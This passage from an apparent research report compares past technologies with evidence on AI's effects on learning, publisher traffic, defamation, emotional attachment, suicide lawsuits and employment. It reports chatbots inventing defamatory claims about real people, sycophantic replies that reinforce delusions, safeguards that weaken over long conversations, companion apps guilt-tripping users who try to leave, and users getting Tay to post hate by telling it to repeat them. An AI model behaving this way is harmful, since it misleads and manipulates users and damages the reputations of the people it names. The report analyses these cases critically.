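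That last finding rests on only 18 people, split between those who gave up ChatGPT and those who began to use it. *Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. A simpler explanation for the poor recall is that people can't quote what they didn't write. Less brain activity is also expected during an easier task, and isn't by itself a sign of harm.

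Comparing AI with search is the most useful way to judge the analogy. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments in which 10,462 people learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links. Those who read the summary developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people, who did not know which tool the writers had used, rated the AI group's advice as less helpful and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun argue that people who use links learn more because they have to find and combine the information themselves. On this account, search engines,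 which people had blamed for making them forgetful, were the better tool for learning.

Evidence from ordinary study habits supports the same conclusion. *PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, but its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) also states that general-purpose chatbots used without safeguards can harm memory and critical thinking.

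The forecast was therefore more accurate than the evidence about search engines justified. People seem to learn less when AI does the work, but the main evidence for that comes from studies of AI. Neither technology has been shown to cause a lasting decline in adults' ability to remember or reason.

### Clicks that no longer happen

Publishers have long let search engines copy and index their pages in exchange for visitors. Google began to weaken that bargain before it used language models, when it introduced *featured snippets* in 2014. These are boxes above the results that quote an answer from a website. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of 112 million searches in which the share of people who clicked on the first result fell from 26.0% to 19.6% when a snippet appeared. AI summaries answer more questions, and answer them more fully, so publishers should lose more visitors in the same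 way.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of those visits. But Google showed summaries mostly for longer searches and questions, and people may click less after those searches anyway.

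*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. Summaries came up in about 42% of searches. In the revised figures, a summary cut clicks on unpaid links by 39.8% and raised the share of searches with no click by 34.5%, but did not change clicks on advertisements. In searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

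People who no longer saw summaries reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. Visitors who had seen summaries stayed no longer on publishers' sites and were no less likely to leave immediately, despite Google's claim that summaries send publishers better visitors. The trial covered only desktop users of one browser and lasted two weeks, which is too short to show how habits change.

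Publishers' financial losses are harder to estimate. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that *Business Insider* lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Google had no AI summaries for most of that period, so they can't explain the whole fall. Still, of the four complaints about search, this one applied most directly to AI-written answers, because the mechanism was already visible in search engines, someone had measured it there, and AI-written answers did more of the same thing.

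### Shah and Bender's warning about checking

*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022), published eight months before ChatGPT came out, responded to proposals from Google researchers and executives to replace lists of links with a language model that would answer like an expert. Shah and Bender start from how people use search results. Someone at risk of eviction who searches for help will find government agencies, charities and some predatory companies. A list lets that person see the range of options and learn to tell them apart, but a single answer may blend them together.

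They expected three problems:

- **The answer would seem final.** In 2021 Google responded to the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" by naming Kannada, which has some 40 million speakers. A list of links would not have endorsed the idea that some language is the ugliest.
- **It would hide the range of sources.** Even if the system added a link, nothing in its design would guarantee that the linked page supported the text.
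- **It might be false.** The user would then be at a dead end that is hard to get out of.

Some of their technical claims are out of date. They wrote that a dialogue agent that could replace a human information specialist would need "science-fiction level advances in technology". One of their examples was a caller who wants a nurse's advice line but doesn't know that the right number depends on the caller's insurance. A chatbot in 2026 can ask about the insurance. But their warning about checking depends mainly on how people behave, and there is now much evidence on that.

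AI companies did add links, so users can still check answers in principle, but the links haven't always been reliable. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four AI search products and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. Newer models may do better.

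Links can also make people less careful. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which adding references raised trust in AI answers even when the references were wrong or invented. The paper's own comparison of AI and traditional search, based on 2.8 million results, found that AI answers were less varied and cited fewer highly credible sources. This quite directly supports the second of Shah and Bender's three concerns.

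The 1% click rate on cited sources, which looks like the strongest evidence for the warning, should be compared with the rate among people who saw no summary. They clicked on a result in only 15% of visits, and many were probably looking for a website, not checking a fact, so most people did little checking even without a summary. The forecast scores "partly" because the sources are still there, but the answers show a narrower range and most readers now see even less of the sources behind them. Shah and Bender were especially worried about children, people with limited literacy and people searching outside their expertise. Whether these groups have suffered most is unknown.

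### False statements with no original author

The four complaints about search all concern pages that somebody else wrote. The most important difference between search engines and language models is that a language model can compose a new falsehood rather than just lead people to an existing one. Courts had only just settled some of the older questions. In August 2022 the High Court of Australia ruled that Google had not published a defamatory newspaper article by linking to it in search results. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for information that someone else provided.

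Neither rule fits the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal at a company owned by the country's central bank. In 2023 he learned that ChatGPT was generating text that said he had gone to prison for taking part in the bribery. A search for his name would have led to articles that described him correctly, but the model combined a real person and a real scandal into a false statement. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but later dropped the case.

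Mark Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Nobody had made that accusation. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT had warned users that it could make mistakes, and Walters had not shown that the company was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

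A false AI summary at the top of a search page may do more damage, because many people see it and few check its sources. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, saying that an AI Overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to Wolf River, customers cancelled contracts, and the pages cited in the summary did not support the claim. If so, anyone who clicked on the links could have discovered the error.

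These cases show that the harm occurs, but not how common it is, since most people never find out what a chatbot has told a stranger about them. They also show that search engines are a misleading precedent for the remedy. Someone defamed on a web page can ask its author to correct it or a search engine to stop linking to it, but a generated statement has no page to remove, and the model may word it differently next time.

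Autocomplete, a smaller feature of search, would have been a better precedent. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for autocomplete suggestions, which had added the words "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed in a businessman's name. The suggestions were Google's own output, and the court required the company to act once it knew about a violation. Google could do that by blocking a phrase. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's. This kept it from repeating the false story about him, but also from giving accurate information about him or anyone else with that name.

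## Early chatbots and emotional dependence on AI

People can come to confide in software that writes its own replies, and to miss it when it is gone. The usual precedent is ELIZA, a program for typed conversation that MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Later forecasters added Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the companion app Replika.

### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA followed a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' statements back into questions. It handled each message in four steps:

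1. The program searched the message for keywords on its list and chose the one with the highest rank.
2. It split the sentence using a pattern attached to that keyword. The pattern "you … me", for example, picks out "hate" from "It seems that you hate me".
3. It put the captured words into a template, here producing "What makes you think I hate you?"
4. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had mentioned earlier.

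Weizenbaum had his chatbot play a therapist because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes how people reacted to ELIZA. A secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but still asked to be left alone with it after a few exchanges. When Weizenbaum suggested recording everyone's conversations with ELIZA, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists hoped that such a program could treat hundreds of patients an hour.

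In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to ELIZA, his simple chatbot, could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant their belief that the program understood them, now called the *ELIZA effect*. He argued mainly on moral grounds that computers should not make decisions that call for compassion or wisdom, however capable they become, and he included therapy among these. He ran no experiment and did not follow users over time, so his account offers good anecdotes about attachment to ELIZA but no evidence about the effects of that attachment.

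### Tay and Replika

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, partly because of an analogy with XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot. XiaoIce had about 40 million users and had caused little trouble, so Microsoft expected a similar bot to do well with young Americans. Users quickly got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases just by telling it to repeat them, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

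Developers concluded from Tay that hostile users would corrupt any chatbot that learned from them in public, and they concentrated on preventing hate speech. A similar failure happened in July 2025, when xAI's Grok praised Hitler on X. The company blamed a faulty update that, for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. But Tay's failure was little help in predicting what would go wrong in private conversations with users who meant no harm.

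Replika offers each user a personal companion. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Days later, Replika stopped its bots from engaging in erotic role-play. Users complained that their partners had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide helplines. The company restored the feature for existing customers a month later.

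Researchers had already described this kind of attachment. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users found the bot intimate and always available, and felt intense loss when the company changed it. A company can thus hurt its users by altering a product they love, and this soon happened with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many people objected, some saying they had lost a friend, that it brought the old model back for subscribers within days.

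### What forecasters expected

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the warnings that grew out of such cases. According to these warnings, human-like language makes people trust a system more than it deserves. They may then become emotionally dependent on it, or tell it secrets without understanding the privacy risks. Weidinger and colleagues' list includes much the same predictions about language models.

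The forecasts included no figures or dates, so scale and time have no score.

| Forecast | Main precedent | Did it occur? | Through the predicted mechanism? | To the predicted people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | ELIZA | Yes | Partly | Not specified |
| Disclosure of secrets | ELIZA | Yes | Partly | Not specified |
| Attachment | ELIZA, Replika | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Distress when a company changes the bot | Replika | Yes | Yes | Partly |
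| Users corrupt a public chatbot | Tay | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Two of the scores for people are "partly" because Replika drew attention to companion apps, but most of the attachment seems to involve general-purpose chatbots. In a 2025 survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more of them had used assistants such as ChatGPT than companion apps.

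### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

That survey was part of the best test of whether people become attached to AI because it seems human. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector produced replies with jokes, claims of having feelings and expressions of interest in the user, while subtracting it made the replies cold and formal. Each survey participant then talked to one randomly chosen version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

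| Outcome | Effect of a warm model compared with a cold one (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Warmth therefore causes attachment. It also makes people rely on a model slightly more without finding it more helpful, which is a mild form of the predicted over-trust. The ELIZA effect also appeared. After a month with a warm model, people rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and were somewhat more inclined to believe that it really is conscious. A single conversation had no significant effect on that belief, though Weizenbaum had thought a very short exposure was enough.

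The result for disclosure fits the forecast less well. People were comfortable sharing personal information with every version, averaging 68 out of 100, and warmth added very little. They may open up mostly because a machine won't judge them, which was part of the explanation Weidinger and colleagues cited, but the trial didn't test that.

Attachment also grew as the novelty wore off. People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while their sadness at the end of conversations increased. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and a month with a warm model had no detectable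 effect on loneliness, depression or anxiety.

### Do heavy users become lonelier?

A four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

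On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so both changes may have had other causes, such as the time of year. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

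Participants were randomly assigned to use voice or text. For the same amount of use, those who typed were slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than those who spoke to it, and they disclosed more about themselves. This was surprising because the forecasts implied the opposite, if a voice makes a chatbot seem more human. The advantage of voice faded among heavy users.

A month may be too short for serious effects to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because those users spent less time with people in person. The link from intensive early use, through continued use, to lower well-being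 was very small, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues also measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the same pattern would appear if isolated people were turning to chatbots. One AI companion user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That person may have been lonely before using the chatbot.

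AI companions also don't seem to be unusually addictive for most people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The psychiatrists who saw promise in ELIZA predicted that chatbots could help treat patients. Weizenbaum objected to the idea, but it has since gained some support. In 2017 Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 70 students either Woebot, a scripted chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen only in the chatbot group.

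In a larger trial, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a language model trained on examples of good therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Over four weeks, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users who had depression, much more than in the comparison group. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the improvement may have come from getting any attention at all. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which doesn't happen when someone confides in an ordinary chatbot.

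Ordinary companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them credited it with stopping them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened without the chatbot, either to those 30 students or to the people whose families blame a chatbot for their deaths.

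These benefits are compatible with the null result from the British trial. Its participants also felt better immediately after talking to a warm model, but the effect shrank over the month and their general mental health did not improve. They were members of the public, many of whom had no symptoms to relieve, and the model had not been trained to provide therapy.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. The totals below use the figure of more than 800 million weekly users from Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

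| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method could alter the figures a lot. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector raises many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake.

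Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. In 2023, about 1.4% of American adults said in a government survey that they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product used by hundreds of millions of people will have many such users. Some may have come to ChatGPT because they were already in distress. It may have made some of them worse and helped others, and the percentages would look the same either way. Showing harm would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use ChatGPT, or who used safer and less safe versions.

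The figure for attachment is a little different, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But it doesn't show how many attached users are worse off.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Individual cases come with a full record of the conversation, but it can still be hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm. The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the court treated the app as a "product" and let claims against both companies go ahead. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

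In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide, and their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

More families sued OpenAI, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among them, over people aged 16 to 48. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that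 day that it was still unclear whether the law would hold the company responsible.

One of the newest cases is the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him through philosophical conversations that life was suffering. It says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, his death is harder than most to attribute to an earlier illness. But these are one side's claims, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

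Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that these suits closely follow earlier ones against Meta. The states allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. Precedents from earlier technologies could matter in court, since a negligence claim depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody expected users to become attached, because Replika's users already had.

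Some lawsuits allege over-trust that doesn't depend on emotional attachment. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. People may follow such advice because it is fluent and the chatbot is usually right, whether or not it seems human. This is one reason the mechanism for misplaced trust is rated only "partly".

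### Delusions over long conversations

The precedents gave little reason to expect that a chatbot might strengthen a user's delusions about things other than the chatbot itself. ELIZA could barely do this, because it had almost no memory and could only repeat the user's own words back. A language model's reply depends on the whole conversation, so if the user has spent hours describing a conspiracy, a reply that adds to it fits the conversation well. A sycophantic model is even less likely to object.

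Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but break its own rules many messages later. A closer precedent than ELIZA came in February 2023, when Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation because long sessions confused it. One had ended with the bot declaring its love for a *New York Times* reporter. Microsoft soon relaxed the limit, and few people connected the problem with mental illness.

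In an August 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Users feel they are talking to a person even though they know they aren't, and Østergaard thought this contradiction might feed delusional thinking. As with sexual deepfakes, the more accurate warning came from a specialist who already worked with the likely victims.

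By 2025 there were documented cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat logs, the chatbot encouraged her, at one point telling her, "You're not crazy." She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis, so the case doesn't show that the chatbot was the main cause. Two of the October 2026 lawsuits also allege that ChatGPT drove people into psychosis.

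Developers can reduce this risk. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about mental health that it had chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. The earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 27% of them, and an updated version did so in 92%. OpenAI's own software graded the replies, and the test did not measure how users fared. But the two scores show that OpenAI had released a model with a serious weakness that better training could largely fix.

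### Rare harms among a billion users

ELIZA also had few users and, unlike companion apps, made no money from keeping them talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six companion apps tried to stop users from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty for saying goodbye.

Even a rare harm can be a serious risk when a product has many users. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a chatbot severely harms one user in 100,000. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 12,000 people. The British trial, with about 2,000 regular participants, would have had only a 2% chance of including any of them, so its finding that an average person's mental health didn't change is no evidence against the harms alleged in court. Likewise, 33 lawsuits are almost no evidence about the average user. Measuring how common severe harm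 is would require health records from a very large number of people, matched with how they used chatbots.

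## Industrial robots, cash machines and office jobs

Forecasters have mostly used social media, search engines and ELIZA to warn people about AI, but they have often used earlier machines to reassure people about jobs. Weidinger and colleagues cited industrial robots when they judged that language models posed a relatively low risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term. Other writers cite the cash machine, which took over the bank teller's most common tasks while the number of tellers held steady or grew.

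### How tellers survived the cash machine

The cash machine looked like an obvious threat to jobs. A transaction cost 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to figures from the writer David Oks quoted in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs but the iPhone did*. In 2011 US President Barack Obama named cash machines as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) compares his remark with data on the number of tellers.

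The economist James Bessen had collected those data. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains what happened in three steps:

1. Branches became cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13.
2. Banks competing for customers opened more branches. The number in urban areas rose by 43%.
3. The tellers' work changed. Handling cash mattered less, and building relationships with customers and selling them financial products mattered more.

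If machines remove a share *a* of the labour needed for each unit of output, the number of jobs stays the same only if output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). For tellers *a* was 0.35, so the number of branches had to rise by 54%. It rose by only 43%, which would leave about 7% fewer urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The new branches explain why teller jobs didn't collapse, but not why the national total rose slightly.

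In Bessen's other, more extreme example, 19th-century power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Assuming weavers worked similar hours, output must have grown about fiftyfold or more. Few products have that much unmet demand, and if *a* reaches 1, the job disappears however much demand grows.

So the reassurance holds only if the machine does some of the tasks in a job and leaves others that are still worth paying a person to do, and if demand grows enough as the price falls.

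### What happened to tellers later

The United States had just under 300,000 bank tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000 in 2023.

Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, attributes the fall in teller jobs mainly to mobile banking. Cash machines had taken over only one task inside the branch, whereas phone apps removed the reason to go there. The share of customers who did their banking mainly at a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. Colson (2024), in *Super ATMs*, reports that the number of US commercial bank branches peaked at 82,965 in 2012. With fewer visitors, tellers had fewer people to build relationships with, so the tasks that had protected their jobs also lost value.

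Many people who tell the story leave out this part. *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, an August 2026 newspaper column from Creators, still explains how the machines turned tellers into trusted advisers. Oks, quoted by (Roughly) Daily, calls the usual version "only the first half of the story".

Schickling uses both halves of the analogy. He thinks AI is still in its cash-machine phase, automating some tasks and making workers better at others, and that serious disruption would require companies to reorganise their work around it. This analogy is more useful than the popular one because it identifies what would make the reassurance fail, though not when that might happen. A teller who heard the reassuring version in 1985 could have worked for another 25 years before it stopped being true, but one who heard it in 2009 had almost no time.

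### What industrial robots did

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to displace some workers. They cited a 2019 Oxford Economics estimate that each new industrial robot displaced 1.6 manufacturing workers on average.

The best-known American estimate is larger. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast those industries had adopted robots in Europe, so that local economic troubles wouldn't distort the result. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This amounted to about 400,000 lost jobs over the period, or 3.3 per robot. The areas that installed the robots lost about twice as many jobs per robot, but cheaper goods created some jobs elsewhere.

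A loss of 400,000 jobs is small in an economy with well over 100 million, so the estimate supports the claim that robots didn't cause mass unemployment, but not the claim that automation always creates as many jobs as it removes.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found a different pattern in Germany. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs made up the loss. Factory workers who already had jobs mostly kept them, often by switching to other work for the same employer. Manufacturing employment fell because companies hired fewer young people. A prediction that AI would also reduce hiring of young people, even if total employment held steady, would have been a good forecast.

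Language models also differ from industrial robots. Robots did a narrow range of physical tasks, and people who couldn't get factory jobs could look for work in services and offices. Language models affect many kinds of office work at once, and a company can start using one without installing machinery.

### An alarm that missed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that US training programmes were offering a record number of diagnostic radiology places, and that average pay in the field was about 48% higher than in 2015.

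Hinton was right that software would become good at reading scans. Bessen had written a year earlier that computers could diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. But reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study that Mousa cites. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose and supervise scans, and teach. Many of the approved programs look for a single condition, and they can do worse at hospitals whose scans differ from the training data. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, as cheaper branches led banks to open more of them.

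Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction, but his advice was about whom to train in 2016, and following it would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. He had inferred the end of a job from the automation of one task, and the teller example shows why that inference is unreliable.

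### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on AI and employment comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to track employment by age in occupations ranked by how much of their work AI could affect. Between late 2022 and September 2025, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while the number of older workers in those jobs rose by 6–9%.

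A struggling company might cut its exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore compared exposed and less exposed workers at the same company over the same period, and still found a 16% relative decline for the youngest group. This comparison rules out shocks that affect everyone at a company equally as the cause, but not shocks that affect particular occupations, such as earlier overhiring of programmers.

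The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. By then, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, not from people leaving or losing their jobs. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology companies and computer occupations, and when they controlled for interest rates and remote work.

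They still describe the results as early indicators and make no causal claim. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They also found no evidence of job losses across the whole economy. But overall figures can easily hide larger falls among young workers. In *'It's not going away'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 0.2% overall in the year to April 2026, but by 3.8% among 22- to 25-year-olds.

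### Studies that find little effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in the US government's monthly household survey. They focused on June to August, when many new graduates are looking for work and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

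This is good evidence against a sudden jobs crisis for graduates, but it doesn't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. The survey also covers graduates of every kind, so a problem confined to a few occupations could be hard to detect.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, focuses on the degrees most exposed to AI. Employment among new graduates with these degrees initially fell by 5 percentage points, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Weidinger and colleagues had suggested that greater inequality might be a bigger danger than mass unemployment, but through a different mechanism. They expected AI itself to create many low-paid jobs, such as checking a model's output, and few highly paid ones.

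### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–19 trend had continued. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million of these jobs, but there were 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

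The number depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole gap. The report's researchers also point to high interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring. The timing supports these explanations for the early part of the decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few employers could have reorganised around it, whereas the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5% in about a year.

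Neither explanation explains later events as well. The effects of pandemic overhiring should fade, and the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in 2024, yet the age gap in the payroll data kept widening until at least June 2026. The report also found that entry-level openings in industries with widespread AI use were 3–8% below their 2021–26 average, while they had barely changed in the wider economy. These figures are hard to reconcile with Schickling's argument that the hiring slowdown is broad rather than concentrated in AI-exposed work. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers, but nobody can say how many of the 1.5 million jobs are missing because of it.

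### Does the condition still hold?

For a reassuring analogy, the first scoring question becomes whether events have matched the reassurance.

| Question | Most jobs will survive (robots and cash machines) | Radiologists will become unnecessary (Hinton) |
|---|---|---|
| Did it occur? | Yes, so far | No |
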